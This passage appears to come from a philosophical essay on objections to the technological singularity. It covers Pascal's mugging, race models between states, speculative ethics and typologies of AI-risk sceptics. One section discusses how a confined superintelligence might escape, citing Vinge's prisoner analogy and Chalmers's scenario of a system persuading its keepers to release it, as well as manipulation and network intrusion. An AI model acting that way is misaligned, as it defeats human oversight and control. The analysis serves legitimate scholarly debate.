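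In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the principle behind such calculations, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals would fail in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that they estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

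Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. Even with p at 0.1 per cent, the figures in the table imply a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, which is 500 times as high. But airlines needed decades of crashes to learn to fly so safely, and a new technology could hardly match their record at the start. Price's comparison is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but we cannot use it to decide how much to spend on reducing that risk.

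*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who cares about everyone's welfare, and finds that the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible. The planner would give up the most if it valued the future nearly as much as the present and expected AI to bring rapid growth, because extinction would then destroy the most. A sceptic may reasonably wonder whether any risk would be small enough for such a planner to ignore.

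### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

The sceptic worries that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. Bostrom (2009) illustrates the worry with a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return its value many times over. Pascal doubts him, and doubts him more as the promised sum increases, because the man is unlikely to have so much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet because he always maximises expected value.

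Yudkowsky, who named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, explains why Pascal may not be able to protect himself by lowering his probability whenever the promise grows. A common way to assign probabilities is to trust simple hypotheses more than complicated ones, and a short description can name a very large number. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and one more arrow produces a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. The mugger can add an arrow and increase his promise far more than Pascal has reduced his trust.

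Some arguments about AI do have this structure. Yampolskiy writes that if we multiply even the tiniest probability of superintelligence by "the infinite value of the Universe", the mathematics seems to be against the sceptics. But an infinite stake makes every precaution infinitely valuable, including those with only a tiny chance of working, so it cannot help us choose between them. Very large finite stakes can cause almost the same problem. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, discusses Bostrom's suggestion that the future might contain 10⁵² happy lives. If that has a 1 per cent chance of being true, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a percentage point saves 10³⁹ expected lives, and no sacrifice anyone could make today would be too great.

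In the more modest calculation, with 8 billion lives at stake, the precaution would save only 0.00004 of a life if p were one in a trillion, so it could be ignored. When the possible loss is bounded, a sceptic who is confident enough can reasonably reject the precaution. But the sceptic has to defend that confidence, because one in a trillion is a very strong claim about the future of a technology.

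Price answers the mugging objection by saying that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, likewise puts the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next hundred years at around 10 per cent, and complains that people hear "nonzero" as "very small". *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, which proposes a principled way to disregard some probabilities, also objects to calling every argument about low probabilities and huge stakes a Pascal's mugging. These arguments answer someone who accepts a risk of several per cent, but not Thorstad or Landgrebe and Smith, who dispute the forecasts behind such figures.

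*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) offers them more useful advice. Before we let an expected loss persuade us, we should be confident of a lower bound on the probability and look for other hypotheses with similar or greater expected losses. A fund that spends everything on one remote danger may be neglecting ten others that are just as bad. If nobody can defend a lower bound, the calculation reflects the attitude of the person making it more than it provides evidence.

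The share of risk removed, f, is no easier to estimate, and it may be negative. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how countries could verify each other's restraint, rules that slow down one country's industry can increase the risk to the world. If they slow the leader late, a follower can catch up when both are already very capable. If a precaution has a 60 per cent chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40 per cent chance of adding a tenth, the average value of f is 2 per cent, and the 4 million lives in the first row of the table become 800,000. If the odds were even, the precaution would be worth nothing at any value of p. So a government should often start by funding research into which precautions help, even if it disagrees with its advisers about when superintelligence will arrive.

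### Whether inevitability makes the objection idle

Anissimov and Mijic think superintelligence "seems hard to avoid", and want people to stop trying to hold off the singularity forever. A stronger version of this remark would appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do:

1. If people ought to prevent a singularity, they can prevent it.
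2. They cannot prevent it.
3. Therefore it is not true that they ought to prevent it.

The argument is valid, and most philosophers accept some version of its first premise. But its conclusion is only about duty. An earthquake is bad even though nobody can prevent it, and people who expect one strengthen their houses. Vinge believed that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", but he thought people could still influence it. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and said that we are free to choose the initial conditions, although the right nudge may not be clear. If a singularity were inevitable, trying to prevent it would be pointless, but it could still be bad, and people could still try to make it less bad.

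The second premise is also stronger than what Anissimov and Mijic claim. A debtor still owes a large debt even if repaying it is hard. Anissimov and Mijic's reason is that people want to be smarter and want machines to do more of their work. That is a reason to think people will choose superintelligence, which implies that they could refuse it.

Chalmers sees such choices as the main uncertainty. He divides his defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages of resources, and motivational ones, which he thinks are the most likely. Most people might lose interest in creating superhuman machines as the event approached, governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means, or the machines might decide that creating successors was not in their interest. However, Chalmers doubts that prevention would work indefinitely and is far from sure that there will be any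 defeaters at all. The philosopher Prinz (2013) summarises this position by calling superintelligence "likely, but not quite inevitable".

On Chalmers's view, desirability objections can affect whether a singularity happens, because it becomes less likely if enough people come to believe that it would be terrible. Anyone who calls it inevitable therefore assumes that these objections will not persuade enough people, or that the people they persuade will not act. Either assumption may be true, but using it to show that the objections are pointless is circular.

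History offers some evidence about whether people act on such worries. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects cases in which governments and inventors delayed or abandoned a promising technology. Countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's design for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb was never built. For centuries nobody built mechanised sawmills in England, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In the early 1990s, the American military research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

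Many of these cases are weak evidence of restraint, because the people involved thought the technology would fail or cost too much. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, looking for people who could have expected to gain substantially from a technology and gave it up because it would harm others. One case it investigates is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering would be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and large countries have so far held back.

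Maas thinks the record is better than rational self-interest would predict, and suspects that it looks worse than it is because people remember the weapons that were built. But he warns that AI lacks several features that helped in the past. Some abandoned projects would have taken long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, and often a single institution controlled the work. AI is developed by many companies, which have profitable products at every stage. The history therefore shows that people sometimes give up a powerful technology, but not whether they could give up AI.

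Believing that a transformation is inevitable may also help make it so. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who think a transformation is certain from those who think it merely likely. They count the historian Henry Adams among the forerunners of the first group. He extrapolated from coal production and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini argue that people who believe AGI is coming feel great pressure to build it first. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

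*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of United States Senate hearings on AI, provides an example. Industry witnesses often described AI as unstoppable, and an executive from the chip company NVIDIA pointed out that software can travel anywhere at the press of a button. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He may have been right, but he was predicting the actions of legislators, including himself.

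### No one, or no one alone

When Chalmers discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent it, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built the first superhuman machine. Vinge used the same reasoning. It supports the claim that no single actor can stop a singularity, but it does not show, as people often assume, that many actors could not stop it together.

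Roussel and colleagues examine the difference with a model in which two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. They assume that racing brings a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe, which harms both sides. A stripped-down version shows how it works. Suppose that the states are equally capable, that victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, that a state racing against a paused rival always wins if there is no catastrophe, and that two paused states have equal chances of winning safely later. A catastrophe costs each state c. The expected result for a state is:

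| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15c |
| **It races** | 0.85 − 0.15c | 0.425 − 0.15c |

If a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (c = 1), racing is better whether the rival pauses (0.70 against 0.5) or races (0.275 against −0.15). Both states therefore race, although both would do better if both paused. If c is 5, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.5 by pausing too and only 0.1 by racing, so a joint pause is stable. A joint race is also stable, because pausing alone is still the worst result. Once c exceeds about 2.3, each state would willingly pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

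In the full model, where one state may be ahead and nobody knows exactly what it takes to win, both sides can also pause without needing to trust each other, or the leader can pause while the laggard races to catch up. Pausing becomes more attractive when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when the states are less certain that anyone can build a superintelligence and so expect less from the race. A feasibility objection can therefore make it easier to act on a desirability objection, by persuading a government that it risks less by waiting.

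The model is limited because it treats each state as a single rational player and relies on surveys for its 15 per cent estimate. One of its authors, Anthony Aguirre, is also not a neutral observer, since his institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence. But the model shows that competition need not always lead to a race. In the model, whether a joint pause is feasible depends partly on how bad the two states' leaders believe a catastrophe would be, which is a judgement about desirability.

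Even two willing states would have to detect cheating. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries gain from mutual restraint but each still has an incentive to advance in secret, so an agreement lasts only while each has time to respond if the other does so. That time may shrink. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that only a giant data centre can train today would need less than half a per cent of the computation in five years, and inspectors would have far more places to watch.

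*The Closing Window* (2026) considers how governments could preserve the ability to restrain AI in case they later decide they must. The possibility of losing that ability complicates the argument from "ought implies can". If people can stop a singularity now but will be unable to in ten years, they cannot escape a duty to stop it by waiting. Any such duty falls on governments jointly. A single laboratory that cannot stop the others has no duty to stop them, but it can still refuse to take part and can support an agreement.

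### Whether a safe singularity is feasible

Anissimov and Mijic answer the fear of replacement by saying that engineers could build empathy into a superintelligence. This is a claim about what people can build, and it needs evidence just as much as the claim that they can build a superintelligence at all. The usual reply to a desirability objection is therefore a second feasibility claim, and a person may accept either claim without the other.

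Yudkowsky and Soares accept that superintelligence can be built but reject the claim that it can be made safe, at least with present methods. Yampolskiy uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for people like this, who accept the danger but doubt that safe AI is possible in theory or in practice. Others doubt that superintelligence is coming but readily believe that it would be harmless, perhaps because people could always turn it off. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that engineers would have to be extremely talented to build a robot that pursued its goals so effectively, and extremely stupid to leave out obvious safeguards. The argument has some force, but it assumes that the talent needed to make a machine powerful is also enough to make it safe, which nobody has shown.

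Chalmers and Vinge both doubted that the obvious safeguard of confining the machine would work. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of his own time, the prisoner would surely think of a way to escape. Chalmers considers keeping superhuman systems in a simulated world from which nothing can leak out. He concludes that this is impossible or pointless, because even watching a system lets information out, and a system that had no effect on us would be useless. If it knew enough human psychology, it could persuade its keepers to release it by offering to cure diseases. He therefore thinks designers would also have to keep information about people out of the simulated world.

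Chalmers is only a little more hopeful about the machine's values. He writes that we should ideally aim for a proof that a system and all its successors would remain benign, but that it would be optimistic to expect one for the first superhuman systems. Safety might be easier to achieve if Immanuel Kant was right that a fully rational being is also a moral one, since greater intelligence might then bring better conduct. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's opposite view, that a mind can want anything, however rational it is.

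Some optimists accept that superintelligence is possible but trust people to intervene once it exists, by withholding resources or weapons, or by shutting it down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that these optimists underestimate what a superintelligence could do, such as manipulate public opinion or break into military networks. They say they accept that superintelligence is feasible, but they imagine something much weaker. The opposite mistake is to assume that a superintelligence could do anything, which rules out every safeguard by definition.

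Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, doubts predictions of doom because each depends on a long series of conditions, and the disaster would not happen if any one of them failed. If ten independent conditions each had a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten would be only 35 per cent. But a safe and happy singularity also depends on a long series of conditions. A fair sceptic should do this calculation for both outcomes, and should also ask whether disaster could arrive by several different routes, since each route adds to the risk.

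It may still be reasonable to demand more evidence of safety than of capability. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart patients to miss as few real ones as possible, while criminal courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Both are right because their mistakes have different consequences.

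The same goes for bets on superintelligence. A precaution that gains 1,000 units if superintelligence is coming and wastes 1 if it is not is worth taking even if the chance that it is coming is only about 0.1 per cent. Launching a system that would gain 100 units if safe and lose 1,000 if unsafe is worthwhile only if the chance that it is safe is at least about 91 per cent. The same person can apply both standards without being prejudiced against machines.

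Safety is also harder to establish than capability. Developers can establish capability by trial and error, since failed attempts usually cost only money, but a failed safety test of a superintelligence might leave no chance to try again. One success anywhere would show that people can build a superintelligence, whereas every superintelligence they build has to be safe. If ten laboratories each had an independent 95 per cent chance of building a safe system, the chance of all ten succeeding would be only about 60 per cent.

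Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on the developers, as with any other product, but he also thinks they can show at most some chance of safe behaviour. If he is right, demanding proof of safety means demanding a permanent ban, and anyone who demands such proof should defend the ban openly. Price's argument also needs a qualification. An emergency room can tolerate false alarms because a night under observation does little harm. A worldwide halt would do much more harm, so it needs better evidence than a research grant does.

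High stakes also don't make a forecast more accurate. A government may sensibly prepare for superintelligence on a 1 per cent chance, but anyone who predicts that it will arrive by 2030 still needs the usual evidence for that date. A company that tells investors its machines will soon surpass everyone, and tells regulators they will be easy to control, likewise needs evidence for each claim. Both are claims about what engineers can do, and building such machines would not show that they are easy to control.

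## Whether debating desirability lends credit to weak forecasts

To argue about whether superintelligence would be good, people have to assume temporarily that it will exist. This does no harm as long as they remember that it is an assumption. Some critics think people tend to forget, and that after a long debate about how to handle a technology, everyone, including its opponents, comes to believe it is on its way.

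### How the "if" drops out

Nordmann made this criticism in his 2007 essay on nanotechnology, where he called the practice speculative ethics. It starts with a conditional, such as "if we could build this", and adds a consequence that sounds urgent, such as "then we must prepare for it". People then discuss the preparations without returning to the "if", and soon treat a bare possibility as a settled fact about the future.

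Research on ageing is his clearest case. He accepts that if we could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that researchers will manage it within a relevant period is already complicit in murder. This misrepresents the doubter, who only thinks there may never be a treatment and has not proposed to withhold one.

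Opponents of a technology can make the same mistake. A critic who answers that immortality would be unjust or dull has also skipped the question of whether it is coming. People may then cite the debate as evidence that it is. Nordmann quotes a 2006 *Guardian* article whose author insisted it was not far-fetched that in thirty years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. He points out that she had not based this judgement on consulting brain scientists or medical researchers, though she did mention that such scenarios had "prompted fierce debate".

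Nordmann's most detailed example concerns brain–computer interfaces. Completely paralysed patients had learned to spell words on a screen by concentrating, with the help of implanted electrodes, training and suitable software. They could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on the subject, a similar rate of progress might bring communication as fast as natural speech by 2020. The extrapolation appeared in the minutes without endorsement or challenge, and Nordmann thinks this is how "if present trends continue" turns into a virtual assurance.

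The date doesn't follow from the figures. At eight bits a letter, ordinary speech of about 150 words a minute comes to roughly 6,000 bits a minute. If the speed kept multiplying by twenty every four years, patients would reach that rate in about 2013. If it instead rose by 38 bits a minute every four years, they would reach about 22 letters a minute in 2020, or four or five words. Two measurements aren't enough to determine which curve applies, if either does.

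A more basic problem is that the patients were operating a spelling device, while the ethical debate was about machines that read minds. Progress with one is no evidence of progress with the other. Nordmann suspects that nobody will ever locate a thought in a single brain, because its meaning is something that people share, but his objection doesn't depend on that theory. Meanwhile, he says, the debate drew attention away from deep brain stimulation, a treatment that was already changing patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch.

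He contrasts this with global warming. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthroughs. They then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. He does not object to far-fetched thought experiments. By his standard, a philosopher may imagine the last human dying peacefully among kind machines to find out what we value, but may not offer the story as a forecast.

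One of Nordmann's targets was Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, and that we should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as an inference from "we cannot rule it out" to "it is as likely as not". That would be a bad inference, but Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved attention. Nordmann dismissed human-level AI as "incredible" with little discussion of the evidence, and it has since come to seem much more plausible. If ethicists are to wait until a technology looks likely, someone has to keep reassessing how likely it is.

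Defenders of speculation reply with the expected-loss argument that a severe enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. They add that if ethicists discussed only likely developments, much scientific work would go ahead without moral guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. They judge a discussion by how much good it does.

The reply refutes any general rule against discussing improbable futures, but it does not answer Nordmann's complaint that people drop the "if". Working out what a precaution is worth means multiplying by the probability, so the defender has to keep the "if". Someone who says "I give this a 2 per cent chance, and here is what I would spend on it" satisfies both Nordmann and the defender. The same person may think that an unlikely cure for ageing deserves some research money, but has no grounds for calling its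 doubters accomplices.

### Three claims in one promise

Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, agree that ethicists should not take forecasts on trust, but they think ethicists should ask about more than whether engineers can build a device. In their terms, a typical promise about a new technology combines claims about feasibility (it will work), usability (people will use it as intended) and desirability (it will meet a real need).

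Their main example is a chip that lets men test their sperm at home. Developers speak more confidently to funders and journalists than to fellow researchers, so Lucivero and colleagues recommend visiting the laboratory, where doubts are discussed openly. There, researchers said the chip was too inaccurate to replace the decisive laboratory tests. To assess usability, Lucivero and colleagues would ask gynaecologists, patients and others how each step would go in practice. The chip is presented as desirable because it offers privacy and comfort, which hardly anyone opposes, but a man who has to keep testing himself for a month and then wait for the gynaecologist's verdict may not find it so comfortable.

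They want scepticism about the first claim, because developers have reasons to exaggerate. The usual fault in the third claim is too little imagination, because it assumes that people will keep valuing what they value now. They argue that the contraceptive pill contributed to the emancipation of women and also of homosexuals, because it broke the link between sex and procreation on which much moral condemnation had rested. Anyone who had assessed the pill beforehand by the morals of the 1950s would have missed much of its importance.

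We can ask the same three questions about the promise that superintelligence will cure all known diseases, which Chalmers listed among the possible results of a singularity. The feasibility claim combines two claims, that someone will build a superintelligence and that it could then find the cures. The second is doubtful partly because biologists learn what a drug does largely by giving it to living things and waiting, and even a superintelligence could not observe ten years of treatment in a week. It might simulate a body well enough to make the trial unnecessary, but that claim needs evidence too. It also matters who is making the promise and to whom, since a company's researchers may tell each other about difficulties that the company leaves out when it presents to investors.

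A cure then has to reach patients. Regulators must approve it, someone must pay for it, and people must be willing to take it. Doctors might hesitate to prescribe a drug whose workings nobody understands, although they already prescribe some. A bigger worry is that many people today don't get medicines that are already cheap and effective, so a lack of new inventions is not always the main obstacle.

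The desirability claim may be open to dispute, even though nearly everyone wants to be healthy, because morals might change if the new medicine also ended ageing. Most people now regard a death at ninety as sad but natural. Their descendants might see it as we see a child's death from measles, and might think it outrageous to risk death by climbing mountains for pleasure.

Nordmann would be wary of this last exercise. He thinks we can judge a proposed technology only from our present standpoint and values, while Lucivero and colleagues call it unduly conservative to judge the future by today's morality. They are right that morals change, but predicting that people will come to approve of something does not show that it is good, since the engineered people Kaczynski describes would also approve of their lives. Future morals are also at least as hard to predict as future machines. Lucivero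 and colleagues try to base their predictions on past cases, which works better for a fertility test than for a singularity, which would by definition have few precedents.

### Critics who borrow the hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, is harsher on the critics. In 2021 he coined the word **criti-hype** for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw reprints the passage in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel writes that entrepreneurs announce that their technology will transform society, and critics keep the prediction of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with dangers: "It's as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes." He includes academics, since university researchers have won large grants to study the risks of one "emerging technology" after another.

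In *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in 2023, Vinsel discussed two visions of AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised that AI would eclipse the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions put together. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter warning about AI and calling for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Vinsel thought both visions were remote from anything businesses could reliably do with the technology. He advised managers to ask what they knew, and on what evidence, before they asked about the implications.

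That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to buy software, but it is less helpful for judging a warning about later systems, which could be sound even if the current ones were useless to business. Vinsel is right that a seller can profit from fear, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, makes a similar point about people who predict ruin while they have something to sell. But Good warned in 1959 that an intelligence explosion might exterminate humanity, when no company was selling anything of the kind, so his warning cannot have been a reworked press release. Even a critic who copied a forecast from a press release might still be right. The forecast's origin is a good reason to check it, but does not show that it is false.

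Vinsel returned to the subject in a 2024 essay, which the education researcher Neil Selwyn summarises in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Vinsel complains that critics who say they care about suffering choose to study "barely existing" technologies. He wants them to start with people's present troubles, such as bad housing or dirty water, and then ask what part technology plays. Selwyn says education researchers are also tempted, while students and teachers struggle with bad ordinary software, to attack emotion-detecting software that hardly any schools use. He adds that such topics attract citations, book contracts and research money.

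Starting from present pain is a good way to find harms that fashionable critics have overlooked, but it cannot reveal harms that have not happened yet.

### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for similar habits in the academic literature on AI and existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future). On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for works that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 records, including 45 duplicates, which they removed. They narrowed the rest to 110 papers by reading the abstracts, then to 81 by reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each one, using a shared list of questions about how it defined AI and risk, how it handled time and probability, and which social and material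 conditions it discussed.

Many of the papers assumed a contest between humans and machines. A large share described uncontrollable AI in terms of consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tended to assume that machines would acquire these properties. Calculations of probabilities and dates were very common. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers create an impression of precision and make the people who publish them look like experts on the future. Almost no paper discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, server farms, investment and politics. Thorstad's was one of the few exceptions.

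The review is useful evidence that scholars, like journalists, drop the "if", but it is weaker than the figure of 81 suggests. Bareis and colleagues mostly report their findings with words like "many" and "almost no" rather than counts. They coded the papers using their own interpretation, and they are plainly critical of the field, complaining in their introduction of "sensationalist and alarmist claims". They also kept only papers whose main subject was existential risk, which would exclude an economist's paper on the supply of chips, so some of the discussion they found lacking may exist elsewhere. They acknowledge that the databases do not cover every view, and cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their search also predates the 2026 studies by Cunningham and colleagues and by METR, which examine computing power and staff in some detail.

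An unstated assumption may also be true, or unnecessary to the argument. The argument about loss of control, for instance, depends on a machine that pursues the wrong aims very effectively, whether or not it is conscious. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems that it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that many researchers had not shown these futures to be plausible. Their checklist for reading such papers is still valuable. It includes the question of whether an author has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI, which readers might also ask about the critics.

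### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource, and many people believe that warnings about extinction are using it up. The *Nature* editorial that Price answered makes this complaint, and he quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who object to an obsession with one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of others. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) were similarly uneasy about stories of superintelligence. One remarked that vivid thought experiments make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. These are opinions, but researchers can at least partly measure whether warnings about extinction draw concern away from other problems.

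In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

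The table shows the average effect of the existential-risk headlines. "Not significant" means that the effect could easily be due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
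| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. The experiments are good evidence against the simple claim that people who read about extinction stop caring about biased algorithms or misinformation.

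The first row of the table, however, gives some support to Nordmann and Vinsel. Reading five headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so warnings do seem to lend credit to the forecasts behind them. A debate might not have the same effect, because these participants read only one side. The forecasts might also deserve the extra credit, and a survey of public opinion cannot show whether they do.

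The survey also cannot show how legislators spend their time or how funders spend their money. Participants can rate one danger nine out of ten without lowering their rating of another, but a legislator who spends the afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend it on deepfakes, and a foundation can spend each million only once. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with the years of speeches, lobbying and news coverage that a politician may encounter.

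Researchers could study committee agendas and grants directly, but they would have to estimate what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose a legislature used to spend ten hours a year on AI, all on present harms, and after a wave of warnings it spends six hours a year on extinction. Present harms lose an hour if the total rises to fifteen hours, and gain two if it rises to eighteen. Their share falls in both cases, to 60 or 67 per cent, so anyone who looked only at shares would report a distraction even if the warnings had increased the time spent on present harms. The same difficulty arises with research money, because a donor who funds work on extinction might otherwise have funded work on biased algorithms or malaria, or kept the money, and work on AI's present harms loses funding only in the first case.

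## How well the two kinds describe actual disagreement

Anissimov set out his classification in a few paragraphs of a magazine article. Other writers divided the same dispute differently, and their categories capture distinctions that "it cannot happen" and "it should not happen" miss.

### Other ways to sort the quarrel

Amnon Eden ran conference sessions on the singularity and co-edited a book in which its defenders and critics replied to each other. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policymakers, he concludes that every careful account of a singularity by mid-century combines superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity, a turning point beyond which we cannot foresee events. But the accounts describe two very different events, one in which people create superintelligent machines and another in which they become superintelligent themselves by merging with their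 technology. Eden says the first scenario is often dystopian and the second usually utopian, and he blames much of the confusion on journalists who mix them up.

Confusing the machine and human versions of the singularity also obscures which objections apply to each. The worry that a more capable species will replace humans is much weaker if humans themselves become that species. Landgrebe and Smith's argument that nobody can write the equations for a mind does not directly apply to surgery that enhances an existing one. A critic could therefore think that the machine version is feasible but terrible, and that the human version is attractive but impossible.

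Yampolskiy's 2021 survey lists some thirty-five objections in six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous. They are objections to worrying about AI, so many of them support the singularity. "Superintelligence is impossible" would also appear on Anissimov's list, but "we can always just turn it off" is a defense of the singularity against people who fear it, and "let the smarter beings win" is an endorsement of the outcome they fear. The priorities group includes the view that something else is more important, which is compatible with any position on whether superintelligence can or should arrive.

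Yampolskiy quotes a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose members reported overall scepticism about both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. Doubt about an explosion makes a singularity less likely, while doubt about a loss of control makes it less frightening and so weakens the case against one. The two are easily confused, because a newspaper could fairly call the panel sceptical on both counts without explaining this difference.

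In *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy instead sort objections by the mistake they see in each. Their headings include "Crux of Time Illusion" and "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". The first includes the argument that AI risk, like overpopulation on Mars, is too remote to worry about. They quote a reply that people are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. Sorting by mistake usefully directs attention to the step from premise to conclusion. Someone may be right that superintelligence is a century away but wrong that preparations can wait, if the preparations also take a century. The drawback is that this method assumes every objection contains a mistake, so even an excellent argument for a distant date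 would be classed as an illusion.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, describes how technical audiences respond when they first hear about the risk. Some deny that the problem is real. Others accept it but deflect, saying that it is unsolvable, that other things matter more, or that it is best not to mention it. Still others propose an instant solution, such as keeping the machine in a box. People who deflect may agree with Russell about both feasibility and danger and still do nothing.

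The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), came closest to Anissimov's division. He placed people on a grid according to when, if ever, they expect AI to surpass humans, and whether they think that would be good. "Digital utopians" expect it this century and welcome it. The "beneficial-AI movement" also expects it this century but thinks a good result will take work. "Techno-skeptics" think it is so far off that worrying about it now is silly.

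| Classification | What it sorts | What it separates that the two-part division merges |
|---|---|---|
| Eden | Versions of the singularity | Objections to superintelligent machines and objections to enhanced people |
| Yampolskiy | Objections to worrying about AI | Doubts that there is a danger and doubts that it deserves attention now |
| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | The same objections, by supposed mistake | Different reasons for the same conclusion, such as a distant date and plain uncertainty |
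| Russell | Responses to a warning | Rejecting the danger, and accepting it but finding an excuse or a quick fix |
| Tegmark | People | Someone who expects a bad outcome in twenty years and someone who expects it in three hundred |

Tegmark's grid is the only one of these that gives each person a position on both questions. It is also easy to test. If everyone who expected superhuman AI soon also feared it, and everyone who thought it was far off was unworried, people would fall along a single line on the grid, and we could predict either answer from the other.

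However, the grid's second question is only whether the outcome would be good, so it groups the utopians with people who expect a good outcome but think no company has the authority to impose it. Anissimov's "should not" is broad enough to include that objection.

### Doubts about the concept

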